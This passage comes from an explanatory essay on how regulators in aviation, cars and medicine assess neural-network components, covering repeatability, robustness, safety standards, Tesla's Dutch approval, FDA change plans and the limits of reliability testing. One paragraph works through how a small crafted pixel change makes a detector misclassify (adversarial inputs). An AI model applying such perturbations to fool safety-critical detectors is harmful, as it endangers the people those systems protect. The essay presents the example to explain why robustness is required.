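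*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that variation from rounding is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found more variation with four GPUs than with two in most cases, and found that using 32-bit numbers largely removed it.

Above temperature zero, the program draws the next token at random, which is a separate source of variation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* counts this as a reason why such systems are non-deterministic by design. But the draws come from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, its seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed makes the draws repeatable, but that rounding needs a separate fix. With both fixes, a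 chatbot's output can be exactly repeatable, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability for large models a "tractable engineering problem". The fuel network needs neither fix, because it draws nothing at random and its computer handles no other users' requests.

Rounding does affect aircraft manufacturers when they train a network on GPUs and fly it on a different chip. Cima and colleagues expect that exact agreement between the two versions may be out of reach, and offer a weaker condition. If f is the trained network and g the version that flies, then for every input x

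m(f(x), g(x)) < ε

where m measures the distance between two outputs and ε is a small number. If the trained fuel network is always within 50 kilograms of the truth and ε is one kilogram, the flying version is always within 51. The condition has to hold for every input, though, and Defour, in *Determinism Is Optional, Predictability Is Not*, a 2026 conference talk, warns that numerical shortcuts such as reduced precision can in some cases change what a network does, beyond adding a little noise.

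### Why predictability is the hard demand

Getting the same answer from a thousand runs of the same test shows how a system behaves on only one input. The braking rule's formula lets an engineer calculate where its output changes, which is at 15 metres for a closing speed of 10 metres per second. A trained detector also has boundaries between "runway" and "no runway", but nobody specified them or has a list of them.

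An image that a network misclassifies can be almost identical to one it classifies correctly. Suppose a very simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a runway if the total is above zero. One image scores 1.5. If every pixel with a positive weight is darkened by 0.02 and every pixel with a negative weight is brightened by 0.02, each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the detector no longer reports a runway. A person would hardly notice the difference. Engineers call the altered image an adversarial input. In 2014 the Google researchers Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy demonstrated the effect on a full-size network, which labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence and, after an imperceptible change,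 a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Random sensor noise is much less likely than a saboteur's carefully chosen change to push every pixel the wrong way at once. But noise, vibration and shifting light alter every frame, so an aircraft will almost never receive the exact image that engineers tested. Repeatable output therefore helps testers more than passengers, who need the network to give similar results for inputs close to the tested ones.

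Local robustness is the formal version of that requirement. A network f is locally robust at an input x if, for every x′,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ implies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

The left side means that x′ is close to x, for example that no pixel or probe reading differs by more than δ. The right side means that the outputs are then also close or, for a detector that outputs a label, that the label stays the same. The toy detector is robust at its image for any δ below 0.015, because changes that small can't reduce its score of 1.5 to zero. This result holds for every image within that distance, including untested ones, so the detector's label is predictable within that small range. The same calculation is far harder for a deep network.

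A proof of local robustness covers only the area around one input, and it doesn't show that the output is right. A fuel network that always reported 900 kilograms would be perfectly robust. The braking rule isn't robust at its boundary, where a centimetre's difference determines whether the car brakes. The engineers chose that boundary and know where it is, so this isn't a concern. People require robustness when they can't locate a component's boundaries.

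### A repeatable network and a random algorithm

Suppose the frozen fuel network reports 950 kilograms in a steep, cold descent when the tank holds 700. Because the network is repeatable, it will make this error every time, on every aircraft in the fleet that carries the same weights. If no test covered the condition, the manufacturer doesn't know about the error or how many others there are. Repeatability would help engineers reproduce the fault once they had found it, but it wouldn't help them find it.

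The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to check whether a large number is prime, is the reverse case because it is random but has a proven limit on its error rate. Each round picks a random number and uses it in a calculation that may show that the candidate isn't prime. A prime always passes, and mathematicians have proved that any number that isn't prime passes a round with a probability of at most one in four. After 15 independent rounds, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 1/4¹⁵, or slightly less than one in a billion, and after 30 it is less than one in a billion billion. Two runs on the same number could in principle disagree because they use different random choices, but as long as those choices are sound, these limits hold even for a number nobody has tested.

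A manufacturer can also put a figure on the fuel network's errors, such as the 0.7% miss rate in the Hoeffding example. That figure is an average over the conditions aircraft happen to meet, so it does not limit the miss rate of an aircraft that flies steep, cold descents every day. The prime test's bound, by contrast, holds for each input separately, and the chance of error comes from the algorithm's own random choices.

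Premise 2 is therefore false if "deterministic" means repeatable, at least for a frozen network on suitable hardware. Repeatability is also the wrong requirement, because a repeatable component can be dangerous and a trustworthy one need not be repeatable. The premise is much stronger if "deterministic" is replaced with "predictable".

### Representative data and the crew's view

Companies that build these systems have long said that the argument over determinism misses the point. In 2020, Aviation Today reported that Luuk van Dijk, the founder of Daedalean, called it "a bit of a red herring" because the system itself is "perfectly reproducible and analyzable". He said the real task is to show that the training and test data represent the randomness of the real world. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation said similarly at the 2025 convention that developers must prove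 their data covers the weather, lighting and geometry in which the aircraft will fly. Aerospace America reported that a panel from Collins, Joby, NASA and the autonomy company Merlin listed "All AI is non-deterministic" among the myths about certification.

The developers have products to sell, but the evidence supports their claims about repeatability. EASA's 2024 list of the main challenges in machine learning includes uncertainty, robustness, unintended behaviour and the limits of human comprehension, but it doesn't include non-determinism. An earlier version of the list, which a NASA presentation reproduces, included "lack of predictability".

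Van Dijk's second adjective is harder to accept. Reproducibility doesn't make a network analysable, as larger networks of the same kind as the toy detector show. Representative data supports a bound on average error, but it can't establish how the network behaves between the data points. Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman, who spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA, told the same convention that the challenge is proving predictability, not performance.

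Understandable behaviour is a separate matter, because different people need to understand different things. The panel in Aerospace America noted that regulations require the flight crew to understand how a system behaves, but not necessarily its internal workings. Pilots already use autopilots whose code they have never read. Cima and colleagues describe a camera system that detects other aircraft and sends the pilot a small cropped image of each one to compare with the view outside. The pilot can use the image in a few seconds without knowing anything about the network's weights.

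EASA's definition of explainability allows for this, because it requires "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how the application produces its results, with detail and timing that suit the person who receives it. But EASA also lists developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators among those who need explanations, and it expects developers and investigators to want a very detailed view of the inner workings, even if the crew needs much less. Repeatability helps investigators get that detail. If the aircraft recorded its probe readings, an investigator can feed them to the same frozen network, get the same 950 kilograms, and then change one reading at a time to find which one produced the error.

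The crew's understanding depends on work the manufacturer has to do first. The manufacturer can tell pilots in the flight manual to trust the fuel figure to within 50 kilograms up to a certain pitch angle only if somebody has established that this accuracy holds, including at combinations of pitch, roll and temperature that no test covered.

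## What car and medical-device regulators ask of learned models

Premise 1 is about certification in general, but the evidence so far comes from aviation. Carmakers and medical-device companies have sold products containing neural networks for years, and their regulators have had to decide what to require of them. If those regulators accept learned models without a link from each requirement to the code, premise 1 holds at most for aviation.

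### Hazards with a fault and hazards without one

Car engineers rely on three standards. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters (up to 4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (up to 3). The standard's table amounts to adding the three scores. A total of 7 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A and a total of 10 gives level D, the most demanding, so the letters run in the opposite direction from aviation's. For example, an automatic braking system might brake hard on a motorway with nothing ahead. If engineers score that hazard 3, 4 and 2, the total is 9 and the level is C.

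For software, ISO 26262 resembles DO-178C. It highly recommends MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in aviation, at level D. It also requires links in both directions from safety requirements through the design to the tests, and a pedestrian detector breaks those links at the same point as the fuel network did.

Suppose the car hits a person pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags because its detector didn't recognise them. ISO 26262 hardly applies, because the camera and chip worked correctly and the code had no bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for the conditions that trigger a wrong response and sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the detector or narrowing the operational design domain.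 They search for unknown ones through road driving and simulation, and stop when the evidence suggests that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard doesn't require them to explain a missed detection in terms of the detector's weights.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues faster than a full standard.) The document covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data sets, the evidence that the component meets its requirements, and monitoring after release. Its scope is therefore close to what EASA calls learning assurance.

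All three standards are voluntary, but European law now also separates faults from other hazards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in defined areas, on defined routes and in car parks. It distinguishes functional safety from operational safety, which covers hazards that arise "without system faults", such as a false or missed detection.

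### Approval before sale and checks afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates and seeks recalls if something goes wrong. According to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview on Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026. Some states, such as California, require permits for driverless cars, but no federal official examines the driving software or demands traceability before sale.

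Europe, Japan, South Korea and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority examines each type of vehicle or component before the manufacturer may sell it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Type approval resembles aircraft certification, so it is a fairer test of premise 1.

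The EU rules for fully automated vehicles treat risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The manufacturer must show that the risk is no higher, both for the system as a whole and for each safety-relevant scenario. In the 2022 text, the Commission suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The manufacturer may use a different measure if it can justify it. At the suggested rate, 10,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year would cause three deaths a year. Unlike aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, the Commission's target covers deaths from all causes, including a network's mistakes.

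Some requirements are equations. When another vehicle cuts in, an automated car with seated and belted passengers must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the braking deceleration (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives 0.83 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.08 seconds, or a gap of 10.8 metres. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. It describes how the whole car must behave, and the manufacturer can meet it with a rule or a neural network, although advocates of symbolic AI would like to see explicit rules of this kind inside the car.

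The Commission requires the manufacturer to explain the software's outline architecture, provide evidence of how it arrived at the system's logic, and list every input with a description of how it affects the car's behaviour. For the braking rule, the inputs are distance and closing speed. For a network that receives camera images, the manufacturer can meet the last requirement if each camera counts as an input, but not if each pixel does. The approval authority then makes spot checks to establish that the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has implemented it. It also tests the car on a track and on the road, and simulates faults in individual units. This assessment traces hazards to safety measures and then to tests, and need not examine the inside of the network.

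### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over, but not to driver assistance. The Forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties in separate votes, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes:

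- Under the 1958 agreement, which includes the EU, Japan, South Korea and Britain, the rules take the form of a binding UN Regulation, and each country recognises the others' approvals. More than half of the agreement's 62 parties took part in the vote, and all of those voted in favour.
- Under the 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada, the rules are a template. Each country decides whether and how to write them into its own law.

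The binding version is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties (at least 13) object within six months. China has also published a mandatory national standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

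The main evidence the UN rules require is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer must argue that its system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. It must also pass an audit of its safety management, show that its simulations and tests are credible, and monitor the vehicles in service. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said at a March session that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the draft's contents, and no item concerns the internal structure of the software.

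Comparing a system with a competent and careful driver requires a lot of judgement. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed guidance that describes this driver as a "technology-neutral comparator". Under the proposal, each manufacturer could explain how it applies the idea, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One company might compare its system with crash statistics and another with a model of how quickly an attentive person brakes. The approval authority must then decide whether each comparison is fair, and two authorities may decide differently even though each must recognise the other's approvals.

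Regulators insist on a fixed version of a learned model. According to a paper on AI in vehicles that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, regulated safety systems don't learn in the field, and the manufacturer has to validate a retrained model again as a new version. This requirement is close to the repeatability that a frozen network can offer.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026 RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, which steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads while the driver watches. The approval is the clearest case of a type-approval authority accepting a driving system that appears to be mainly learned. Tesla has described its American software since version 12 as "end-to-end", meaning neural networks turn camera images into driving commands with little hand-written code. Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026), of Reuters, report that Tesla relies primarily on cameras and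 AI, while most competitors use several kinds of sensor. But RDW says the European and American versions are not comparable, and it hasn't published how much of the European version is learned.

Tesla used two legal routes, UN Regulation 171 and Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed. Article 39 allows exemptions for new technology that existing rules don't fit, if the manufacturer shows at least equivalent safety. The Finnish transport agency Traficom describes two departures from the existing rules, neither of which concerns how the software reaches its decisions: the driver doesn't need to be physically involved in driving at all times, and the car can adapt its speed to other traffic.

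The evidence included documents on more than 400 requirements, 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 13,000 rides with customers on board and 4,500 track scenarios (Electrek, 2026). RDW says it added more than 1,000 test runs of its own, spent more than 3,000 hours on testing and had its data experts review Tesla's statistics. It compared European test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. In its two public explanations of the approval, RDW discusses driving tests, statistics and driver monitoring, but not neural networks. Manufacturers share confidential information with RDW, so its reviewers may have looked inside the model, but RDW doesn't cite any such inspection as a reason to trust the system.

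RDW attached these terms:

- The driver remains responsible and must be able to take over at once. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are available, and the car disables the system for a time if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings.
- Tesla reports on the system's safety every month, although the law requires only one report a year.
- The approval applies only in the Netherlands until EU countries vote on it, although other countries may recognise it in the meantime.

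NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that independent researchers called the safety statistics Tesla had given RDW misleading marketing. RDW replied that it had also relied on its own investigation. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* whether RDW had tested the system in other EU countries and how reliably the car notices that a driver is holding something. RDW's own wording has also become more cautious. In its first explanation, RDW said driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it said "at least as safe".

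In June RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". At an average of 50 kilometres per hour, that is 480,000 hours. A fleet that only just met the Commission's indicative target for fully automated vehicles would be expected to have about 0.05 deaths in that time, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence that the system meets the target.

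Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch in approving the system, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, and the EU's members may vote on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the population. Objections have concerned speeding and driver attention. Sweden's transport administration opposed a setting that let drivers exceed the limit by up to 50%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a lower cap in November. On 4 December, Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that France, which had opposed approval, would vote in favour. If the vote fails, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals based on it end too.

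The case shows that an authority will accept road tests and statistics as sufficient evidence for a largely learned system if an attentive human supervises it, but not that any authority would approve the system without the human.

### Software standards for medical devices

The medical examples below use a hypothetical program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. When its neural network detects a possible bleed, the program moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue.

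IEC 62304 is the international standard for how companies develop and maintain medical software. Software is in class A if a failure can't cause injury, class B if it can cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it can cause serious injury or death. Manufacturers must trace system requirements to software requirements, tests and the measures that control risks. Only class C requires a detailed design for every unit of the program, and no class requires a counterpart to MC/DC.

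IEC 62304 also has a category called "software of unknown provenance". It covers ready-made software that wasn't written for medical use, and older software without adequate development records. In classes B and C, the manufacturer has to state what it needs the component to do, check the published lists of known faults and test the result, but doesn't have to reconstruct how the component was developed. A network that the manufacturer trains itself falls outside this category. But under it, long before deep learning, medical regulators accepted components whose code nobody had traced to requirements, such as commercial operating systems, even in class C devices.

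### How the FDA weighs benefit against risk

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale. For new kinds of device and the riskiest ones, the law requires it to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. Most AI devices take a shorter route, called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

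Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the program flags 45 of them along with 95 scans of healthy patients. The 45 patients get attention sooner, the other five wait their normal turn, and the 95 false alarms push some scans further down the queue. Since a radiologist still reads every scan, the benefit probably outweighs the harm. If a hospital used the same network to decide which scans nobody needs to read, five patients with bleeding would go home untreated. Only the first use is likely to win approval, even though the network is equally accurate in both. In aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer can't excuse a catastrophic failure condition by showing that the aircraft saves lives elsewhere.

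Submissions to the FDA include documentation of software requirements, design and testing, and the agency recognises IEC 62304 as a way to provide much of this. Draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends that manufacturers describe the model's architecture, show that the test data are independent of the training data, and report performance for different groups of patients. These recommendations cover where the model came from and how accurate it is, not what its individual weights do.

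The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices held about 1,250 entries in July 2025 and was growing by more than 200 a year. Roughly three-quarters of the entries are in radiology. Nearly all of the devices use machine learning, although the list doesn't record which ones do. The FDA approved a device with a neural network as early as 1995. That device, PAPNET, searched cervical smears for the most suspicious cells and displayed them for a person to examine.

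### How a change control plan works

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review when it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a network can easily count as such a change. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The process could go as follows for the bleeding detector, which works with scanners from two makers.

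1. The manufacturer describes the planned change. It wants to retrain the network on images from a third maker's scanners and add them to the list of supported equipment. The purpose of the device stays the same.
2. It writes a protocol. This sets out how it will collect and label the images, how it will retrain the network, which tests the new version must pass and how hospitals will receive it. For example, the new version must be tested on 400 bleeds from the new scanners that played no part in training, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds must be at least 88%. It must also do no worse than before on the two existing makers' scanners.
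3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the change, such as the chance that the retrained network gets worse for some group of patients, and explains how the protocol controls them.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. When the images are ready, the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the new version finds 368 of the 400 bleeds, or 92%, the interval starts at about 89% and the version passes. The manufacturer records the result, updates the instructions and releases the version without another submission.
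6. If the new version finds only 356, or 89%, the interval starts at about 86% and the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

The plan wouldn't allow the manufacturer to use the network on children if the FDA had authorised it only for adults, or to let it decide which scans to leave unread. Those changes need a new submission. The FDA accepts each new version based on outcomes measured by an agreed method, and nobody has to explain which weights changed or why. Under DO-178C, the team must revisit the requirements, design and code that a software change affects.

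### The EU AI Act's duties for medical AI

The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical devices to those in the existing device rules. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an independent body to assess the product. The bleeding detector qualifies because software that informs a diagnosis generally needs this assessment. Manufacturers certify the simplest devices themselves, so the Act does not treat those as high-risk under this test.

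For a high-risk system, the manufacturer must manage risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, allow effective human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The system must also record events automatically for what the Act calls "traceability", which here means a record of what the system did rather than aviation's link between requirement and code. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and the assessment body examined don't trigger a new assessment, so the Act allows something like the FDA's change control plans.

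The original timetable applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The EU has since amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law now in force. The Commission's proposal for that law moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the 2027 date is no longer safe to plan around. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that covers cars and aircraft, where the duties apply to products only once the EU writes them into each sector's own rules.

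### How much each regime asks about the inside of a model

| Regime | Traceability | Evidence of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | From safety requirements to software design and tests | Tests against requirements |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | From hazards to safety measures and tests, with spot checks | No more risk than with a human driver, overall and in each relevant scenario |
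| UN regulation on automated driving | From safety claims to supporting evidence | At least the level of a competent and careful driver, with monitoring in service |
| US federal rules for cars | None before sale | Investigations and recalls after sale |
| IEC 62304 | From requirements to tests and risk controls; detailed design of each unit in class C | Tests against requirements |
| FDA review | Software requirements, design and tests | Performance on patient data, and benefit against risk |
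| EU AI Act | Origin of the data, design choices and logs of operation | Declared accuracy and robustness |

ISO 26262 comes closest to the traceability that premise 1 describes, but it is a voluntary standard, and the car industry had to supplement it for learned components. The binding rules, apart from the American ones for cars, also require traceability, but they allow the network to be treated as a single part with a stated function. None of them requires determinism as such, though change control and retraining rules make sense only if each version is fixed. Outside aviation, then, manufacturers do not have to trace every piece of the implementation, and premise 1 is true only in the weaker sense that they must connect hazards and requirements to evidence. Manufacturers of learned components have managed to do this.

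Regulators who rely on outcomes have to trust the measurements. RDW's critics questioned the statistics and the range of conditions, and an auditor checking traced requirements would not have settled either point. Outcomes are also easier to measure in these industries than in aviation. Hospitals hold thousands of old scans with known diagnoses, so a manufacturer can test a network on real patients' data without putting any of them at risk.

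### When a clinician checks the output

Having a clinician review a device's output changes both its risk and the evidence used to evaluate it. For devices that help radiologists find disease, manufacturers often run a reader study, in which the same doctors interpret the same scans with and without the software. The FDA then judges the combined performance of doctor and device. Under IEC 62304, manufacturers may also count risk controls outside the software, such as healthcare procedures, when they choose its safety class. A reliable human check can therefore lower the class and the amount of documentation, much as a less severe failure condition lowers the assurance level of aircraft software.

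US law goes further for some software that advises clinicians, which doesn't count as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't rely primarily on them. This is the closest US medical law comes to rewarding a symbolic design, since clinicians can more easily check a recommendation that cites a guideline and the patient's blood results than one from a neural network. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, however, so the bleeding detector would remain a device even if clinicians could review the basis for its output.

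A clinician's check on a model is worth less if the clinician tends to agree with it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Drivers also have less time to check than radiologists do. A radiologist can look at a scan for several minutes, while a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 56 metres in the two seconds that a driver might need to notice a mistake and take over. RDW's approval of Tesla's system relies on a weaker human check than most radiology devices do.

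When no clinician checks a device's output, the device itself has to meet the standard. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result that no specialist needs to interpret. Its maker tested it on 900 patients in primary-care clinics, against accuracy thresholds fixed in advance. The device correctly identified about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and roughly 90% of those without it. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of the eye disease, and only photographs from one camera model.

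## The limits of testing and the value of a simple second channel

The FDA could judge IDx-DR on 900 patients because it accepted a device that misses about one diseased patient in eight. A regulator that allows only one failure in a billion hours needs far more evidence than testing can supply for a neural network or any other complex component. Engineers therefore have a numerical reason, independent of traceability, to put a simple, verified part beside the complex one.

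### How long a component must run without failing

Suppose a component fails at random moments, at an average rate of p per hour. Its chance of getting through one hour is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through t hours is (1 − p)ᵗ, which is almost exactly e^(−pt) when p is small. Testers run the component for t hours and see no failure. If the true rate were p or worse, they would have had at most an e^(−pt) chance of such a clean record. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below p, they need that chance to be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal gives the shortest test that will do:

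t = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the required test time is 3 divided by the failure rate. For one failure in a billion hours, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop. A fleet of a thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to 4.7 billion hours.

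*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why a random failure rate applies to software even though software doesn't wear out. A program gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input, and the randomness comes from which inputs it happens to receive. If a fraction p of inputs triggers a fault and K inputs arrive each hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or roughly 1 − e^(−Kpt). The frozen fuel network fits this description because it repeats its error in every steep, cold descent of the same kind, but nobody knows when the next such descent will come.

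Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also went through the obvious ways to shorten the test:

- Testers can run many copies at once. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for the first failure is ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies side by side it is still 114 years.
- They can run the tests faster than real time. This works for a system that makes one decision a month, since at a tenth of a second per test the job takes 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second and has little spare speed.
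- They can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on fewer than 0.1% with six removed. On that trend the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show itself.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same kind of calculation to cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, more than twelve years. Showing that the car is 20% better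 than average takes about 5 billion miles, because testers must then tell two similar rates apart by counting crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since covered almost that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

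| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The injury figures rest on plenty of data. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 180. Even for serious injuries, the gap between about three crashes and an expected 58 is far too wide to be luck. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently reached a similar result from about 50 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes that a person would normally report to the police per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were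 81% lower, as ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving a Waymo, the formula would put the upper limit at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national average of 1.09. A single death would raise the distance needed to show a lower rate to about 435 million miles. The national average is also a poor comparison for city streets, and Waymo advises against using it.

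The mileage also covers only some driving conditions, since Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and none of its cities gets much snow. The comparison pools every version of the software so far, whereas the formula assumes one unchanging system. A new release may bring new faults, so strictly the count of miles starts again with each one. Before releasing each version, Waymo judges whether it is safe enough by a safety case and a set of acceptance criteria, not by the mileage record.

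None of this comes near aviation's target. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 14 million hours. Having no failures in that time would support a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, more than 200 times what the FAA permits for a catastrophic condition.

### Hand-written software has the same problem

The exposure formula applies equally to trained weights and hand-written code because it treats the component as a closed box. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds of another 1,000 hours without one. To give even odds of a billion more hours, the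 observer must therefore first see a billion hours without failure or start out almost convinced that the component is that reliable.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong starting belief, and found that each kind supports only a modest claim. If a company's development method has succeeded in all n of its projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes, the chance that the next product falls short is still about 4.5%. Debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are found and fixed early and the rare ones remain. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Rebuilding the system in hardware doesn't help if the hardware has to be as complicated as the software.

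A mathematical proof can cover every input, which no test can. But it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no case where proofs had done so.

Littlewood and Strigini report that the committees that wrote the aviation software standard considered numerical targets for software errors but dropped them because no existing method gave reliable enough figures. DO-178C therefore lists development objectives and gives no failure rate for code. Littlewood and Strigini regarded such objectives as good practice that falls far short of demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

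Car researchers came to the subject later and largely separately. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock had cited neither of the 1993 papers. Phil Koopman, an American specialist in automated-vehicle safety, added in the same exchange that Kalra and Paddock's calculation was now dated because researchers had since explored its limits.

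Testing can't show that a learned flight controller meets aviation's target, which supports premise 2 of the argument from certification. But it can't show this for a large hand-written controller or a reasoning engine with thousands of facts either, so being symbolic doesn't help a component that is too complicated to check. Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting the safety-critical functions into separate subsystems that are simple enough to analyse and as independent as possible of the main controller.

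### Why separately written programs fail together

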